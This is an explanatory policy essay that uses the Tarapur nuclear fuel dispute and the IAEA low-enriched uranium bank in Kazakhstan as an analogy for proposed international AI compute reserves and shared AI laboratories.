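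Remote use has changed the most. Officials in 1985 had about a hundred machines to control and still couldn't guard the terminals. A cloud company can now rent chips remotely to thousands of customers. Unlike the Americans in Delhi, it can record every login automatically and close an account in seconds. But few cloud customers would let their provider read the programs they run, as the old safeguard plans required.

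## Nuclear fuel supply and the international fuel bank

Most nuclear power stations run on enriched uranium, which contains more of the isotope U-235 than natural uranium. Natural uranium has about 0.7%, most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. Urenco, which has British, Dutch and German owners, and state-backed companies in Russia, China and France do nearly all the world's enrichment. Few new countries start enriching uranium, partly because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Enriching uranium to 5% takes more than two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%.

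### The promise to Tarapur

The Tarapur power station, near Bombay, has two American reactors. In 1963 the United States promised to supply all the enriched uranium the reactors would need over their expected life of 30 years. India promised to use only American fuel, to keep it out of weapons, and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It also agreed not to reprocess the used fuel without American consent. Reprocessing extracts plutonium, which can go into reactors or bombs. A State Department fact sheet printed with the hearings of the U.S. Senate (1980) sets out these terms.

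In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came not from Tarapur but from a Canadian research reactor that probably used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

Under the US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers could get American fuel only if it opened all its nuclear facilities to the IAEA, a condition called full-scope safeguards. India accepted inspections at Tarapur but refused them at plants it had built itself. The act also applied to existing US supply agreements, though it gave countries two years to negotiate.

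### The 1980 shipment

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, decided whether to grant export licences. In April 1978 its members split 2–2 on a shipment of 7.6 tonnes to Tarapur, and President Carter used a power in the new act to send the fuel anyway, as he explained in the White House's *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*. The commission approved another shipment in March 1979. Two larger applications, for 39.7 tonnes in all, were still pending when the two years ended on 10 March 1980.

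The commission voted 4 to 0 in May to refuse them. Its *Memorandum and Order* (1980) said Congress had meant the deadline to work like a "guillotine". The State Department replied that India had applied before a separate filing deadline in September 1979, and that the first deliveries should have taken place before March. Much of the delay was Washington's fault, because the State Department took from August 1979 until 7 May 1980 to answer the commission's questions.

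Carter overruled the commission again in June. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980), he warned that if the fuel did not arrive, India could claim that the United States had broken the agreement and that India was free to reprocess the spent fuel. The roughly 200 tons of spent fuel contained more than a ton of plutonium. Officials also wanted India's goodwill after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Soviet Union had offered to supply fuel for Tarapur.

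Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, told the Senate hearings that this amounted to blackmail. He added that the agreement would expire in 1993, when India could use the plutonium as it liked. Senators John Glenn and Abraham Ribicoff, who had worked on the 1978 act, asked how the United States could refuse other countries if it made an exception in the act's first real test.

Congress could stop the shipment only if both chambers objected. The House voted 298 to 98 to object, but the Senate let the shipment through by 48 to 46 after Carter telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

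India still could not rely on the fuel arriving on time. In April 1981 its government told the Lok Sabha (1981), the lower house of parliament, that only one of the two shipments had arrived and that late deliveries were making the station difficult to run. India had asked the United States to guarantee an uninterrupted supply, and the United States had formally replied that the agreement made a guarantee unnecessary.

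In July 1982 the United States and India were close to agreeing that France would take over supplying fuel for India's Tarapur plant, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US, India mend diplomatic fences; Mrs. Gandhi seeks to change pro-Soviet image*. India's foreign minister told parliament in October that France would do so within the 1963 agreement, which otherwise stayed in force (Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982)). The United States thus no longer had to supply fuel but kept its controls on what it had already sent. France later also required full-scope safeguards, and India then bought fuel for Tarapur from China and Russia.

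### What the promise was worth

The 1963 promise protected India roughly to the extent that breaking it would hurt the United States. India had a stock of used fuel that worried Washington, and other countries were willing to replace the American supply. India also didn't need the fuel immediately. Victor Gilinsky, one of the commissioners, noted that it already had enough fresh fuel to run Tarapur until the beginning of 1983, and that the disputed shipments would extend this to about 1985. A country with no fuel in reserve and no other supplier would have had to accept the new conditions or shut its reactors.

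The State Department argued more generally for keeping the promise because an unreliable supplier encourages its customers to build their own enrichment plants. That risk gives every supplier some reason to keep its word, but Congress knew the argument when it changed the law in 1978.

The dispute over American supply lasted until 2006, when Congress let the president exempt India from several requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. In the 2008 cooperation agreement, the United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve that would last the lifetime of the country's reactors. The Indian strategic analyst Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, complained that Washington had kept the right to suspend supply on its own, as it had done at Tarapur. The reserve is probably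 the better protection, because a later Congress can stop future deliveries much more easily than it can recover uranium already stored in India.

### The bank in Kazakhstan

Few countries can buy decades of fuel in advance. The IAEA's board decided in December 2010 to set up a shared reserve, which the agency owns and Kazakhstan operates at a metal plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk. Donors gave $150 million, enough for about 20 years, according to NucNet, a nuclear news agency. The donors included the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway, Kazakhstan and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity.

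The bank was fully stocked in December 2019 with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The IAEA says this is typically enough to fill one large reactor or to refuel it three times. The disputed 39.7 tonnes would have run Tarapur's two small reactors for about two years. At that rate, 90 tonnes would have lasted about four and a half years.

A country can buy from the bank only if it meets five conditions, which the IAEA publishes:

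- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the fuel supply to one of its power stations.
- It cannot get fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way.
- The IAEA's latest annual report on inspections found that the country had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
- The IAEA's board is not considering any problem with the country's inspections.
- The country has an agreement that opens all its nuclear material to IAEA inspection.

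The agency's director general decides whether a request meets these conditions and keeps the board informed, so the donors have no vote on individual requests. The buyer must pay the full cost of restocking the bank and may use the uranium only for power-reactor fuel. The buyer also needs the agency's permission to enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it on.

No country is publicly known to have drawn on the bank. The commercial market has rarely failed, and a government that expects trouble can usually find another supplier, as India did. The conditions also exclude some of the countries most likely to be cut off. India would not have met the last condition in 1980 because it refused full-scope safeguards, and Iran's disputes with inspectors have come before the board for years. The bank is for a country that has followed the inspection rules but lost its supplier for another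 reason, such as a war or a trade dispute.

Getting the uranium out could also be difficult. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA needed an agreement with Russia to carry uranium across Russian territory (World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements*). A factory elsewhere must then turn the uranium into fuel assemblies that fit the particular reactor. Russia keeps its own guaranteed reserve at Angarsk in Siberia (The Astana Times).

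### Fears of losing the right to enrich

Several developing countries thought the bank would help suppliers stop them from enriching uranium. In 2004 President George W. Bush had proposed that suppliers refuse to sell enrichment equipment to any country that did not already have a working plant. A country with guaranteed access to fuel would find it harder to argue that it needed its own plant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and these governments did not want to give up part of that right in exchange for guaranteed fuel. The IAEA's board approved the bank by 28 votes to none, but six members abstained, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa.

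The IAEA replied that the bank does not affect any country's right to develop its own fuel plants and must not distort the commercial market. The rules are consistent with the first claim, since none of the five conditions requires a country to give up enrichment. Supporters hoped that fewer countries would want to enrich, but the bank's 90 tonnes is too little to replace a national programme.

The pressure to give up enrichment has come mainly through separate agreements with supplier countries. The United Arab Emirates renounced it in a 2009 agreement with the United States, a year before the board voted on the bank. Brazil has continued to enrich uranium.

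### Chips for Peace and shared laboratories

Several writers have proposed similar arrangements for AI. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its name from "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology. It proposes that member countries regulate dangerous AI models at home, share the benefits of safe ones with poorer countries, and keep advanced chips and cloud computing from outsiders who might undercut the rules. A central body would write the standards, and each government would enforce them on its own companies.

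O'Keefe wants the receiving countries to help decide what they get, which could be cheap access to models, computing capacity to run them, or cash. He also warns that a country might leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. India had a similar advantage over the United States because the old fuel was already at Tarapur.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes further by proposing that states need an international agency's approval of their AI regulation before they can import advanced chips. Under the proposal, the United States, its allies and private companies would also pool money for a joint training cluster.

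Other plans leave the United States out. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that countries with strong AI research but too little computing power build leading models together. They warn that renting foreign machines would make these countries increasingly vulnerable, yet their plan assumes that American companies will keep selling the countries chips. In the clusters Epoch AI had identified by October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States.

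Public AI (2025) calls its version an "Airbus for AI", after the European planemaker that several governments backed to compete with Boeing. An international laboratory with public and private funding would train open models and make them free to use, according to an article in the Taipei Times (2025).

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the most detailed plan. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The proposed project is based on Intelsat, the American-led consortium that ran the first international communications satellites. The leaders of all nine of the project's founding countries would have access to kill switches for its data centres, so that the United States could not simply take over the project.

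| Proposal | Members | Location | Who benefits | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | US and democratic allies, open to most states | No shared machine | Poorer members, on terms they help to set | Expulsion, with loss of chips and software |
| Belfield | US, allies and companies | A joint cluster | The joint project | No chip imports without approved regulation |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Mid-sized AI powers | A few shared sites, not named | Members, possibly in proportion to what they give | None stated |
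| Public AI | Europe and other middle powers | An international laboratory | Anyone who downloads the models | Hard to apply to published models |
| Forethought | Nine founders, others may buy in | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | Investors by share, with 10% for all cooperating states | Exclusion from AI-related trade |

Forethought gives the United States 52% of the shares and requires a two-thirds majority for major decisions, such as releasing a model. But companies could buy up to 23% of the shares without getting votes. If they bought them all, and only voting shares counted, the American share of the votes would be

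52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%

which is just over two-thirds. The United States would then need other countries only because the proposal also requires agreement from two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves that second requirement out.

Analysts disagree about whether pooling would work. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep some independence. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht thinks middle powers are badly placed to compete with the leading developers and that any sovereign strategy short of competing is "sovereignty theatre".

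Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, treats pooling as one option among several and puts more weight on controlling something the United States needs. The Tarapur case supports that advice, because India had plutonium to bargain with. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to Anthropic's Mythos model for institutions in all 15 partner countries, less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended it to them, and none of those countries had comparable leverage at the time.

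### How far the comparison holds

Uranium in a sealed cylinder is as useful after 20 years as on the day it arrived. Rented compute cannot be stored at all. AI chips can be stored, but newer chips soon make them a poor use of electricity and space. A reserve of 10,000 H100s, which came out in 2022, could do no more calculation than about 4,000 GB300s from 2025.

Inspectors have had decades to work out how to check nuclear fuel. They count the cylinders, weigh them, measure the enrichment, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. Inspectors can also count chips, but they can't tell by looking at a chip whether someone is using it to design a drug or a weapon. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) calls AI "omni-use" because a user can switch from a harmless task to a harmful one in the middle of a conversation. O'Keefe says hardware for verifying how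 chips have been used is at an early stage, and that nobody knows how well it would resist a determined government.

The supply chains also differ. When American law stopped shipments to Tarapur, France had its own enrichment industry and could take over. France could not do the same with chips today, because it would have to get them from Nvidia or another company whose products American export law covers. A compute bank that bought its chips from Nvidia would depend on the government its members wanted protection from.

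### What a compute reserve would have to promise

A useful reserve would have to promise working computer time, within days and for a fixed period, on machines that it replaced regularly. Suppose a country's hospitals and ministries needed the equivalent of 5,000 H100s to keep their AI systems running for 90 days after a cut-off:

5,000 × 24 × 90 = 10.8 million GPU-hours

Keeping that many chips idle for an emergency would be very expensive. At the rental price of $2.50 an hour used earlier, a year of idleness would cost

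5,000 × $2.50 × 8,760 ≈ $110 million

The fuel bank's entire 20-year budget would last about 16 months, so the chips would have to do other work in normal times. For example, a national research computer could take part if its users accepted that an emergency might interrupt their projects.

The reserve could avoid most of the inspection problem by offering access to finished models instead of bare chips. Its staff would load an agreed set of open-weight models, and customers would only send questions, so they could not train a secret model on the machines. The staff would still have to watch for dangerous requests. Adding a closed model would require its developer to hand over the weights and the US government to allow it, which raises the same difficulties as the assurances that allies wanted after June 2026.

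The United States would also have to agree to the customer rules before anyone needed the reserve. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access is aimed at Chinese customers, but BIS could extend it to other countries or refuse to license replacement chips. Spreading the machines over two or three host countries would protect members if one host changed its mind, but not if the United States refused.

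The reserve would need published conditions like the fuel bank's, and an official who could approve requests without asking the chip suppliers. The United States would probably insist on excluding countries and companies under its sanctions. Such a reserve might have helped a Canadian hospital that lost access to its AI model in June 2026, but not Nayara if the United States had sanctioned it too. Ninety days would give the hospital time to move to another supplier. That is too short to build a data centre, so a country that still had no other supplier after ninety days would lose the service.
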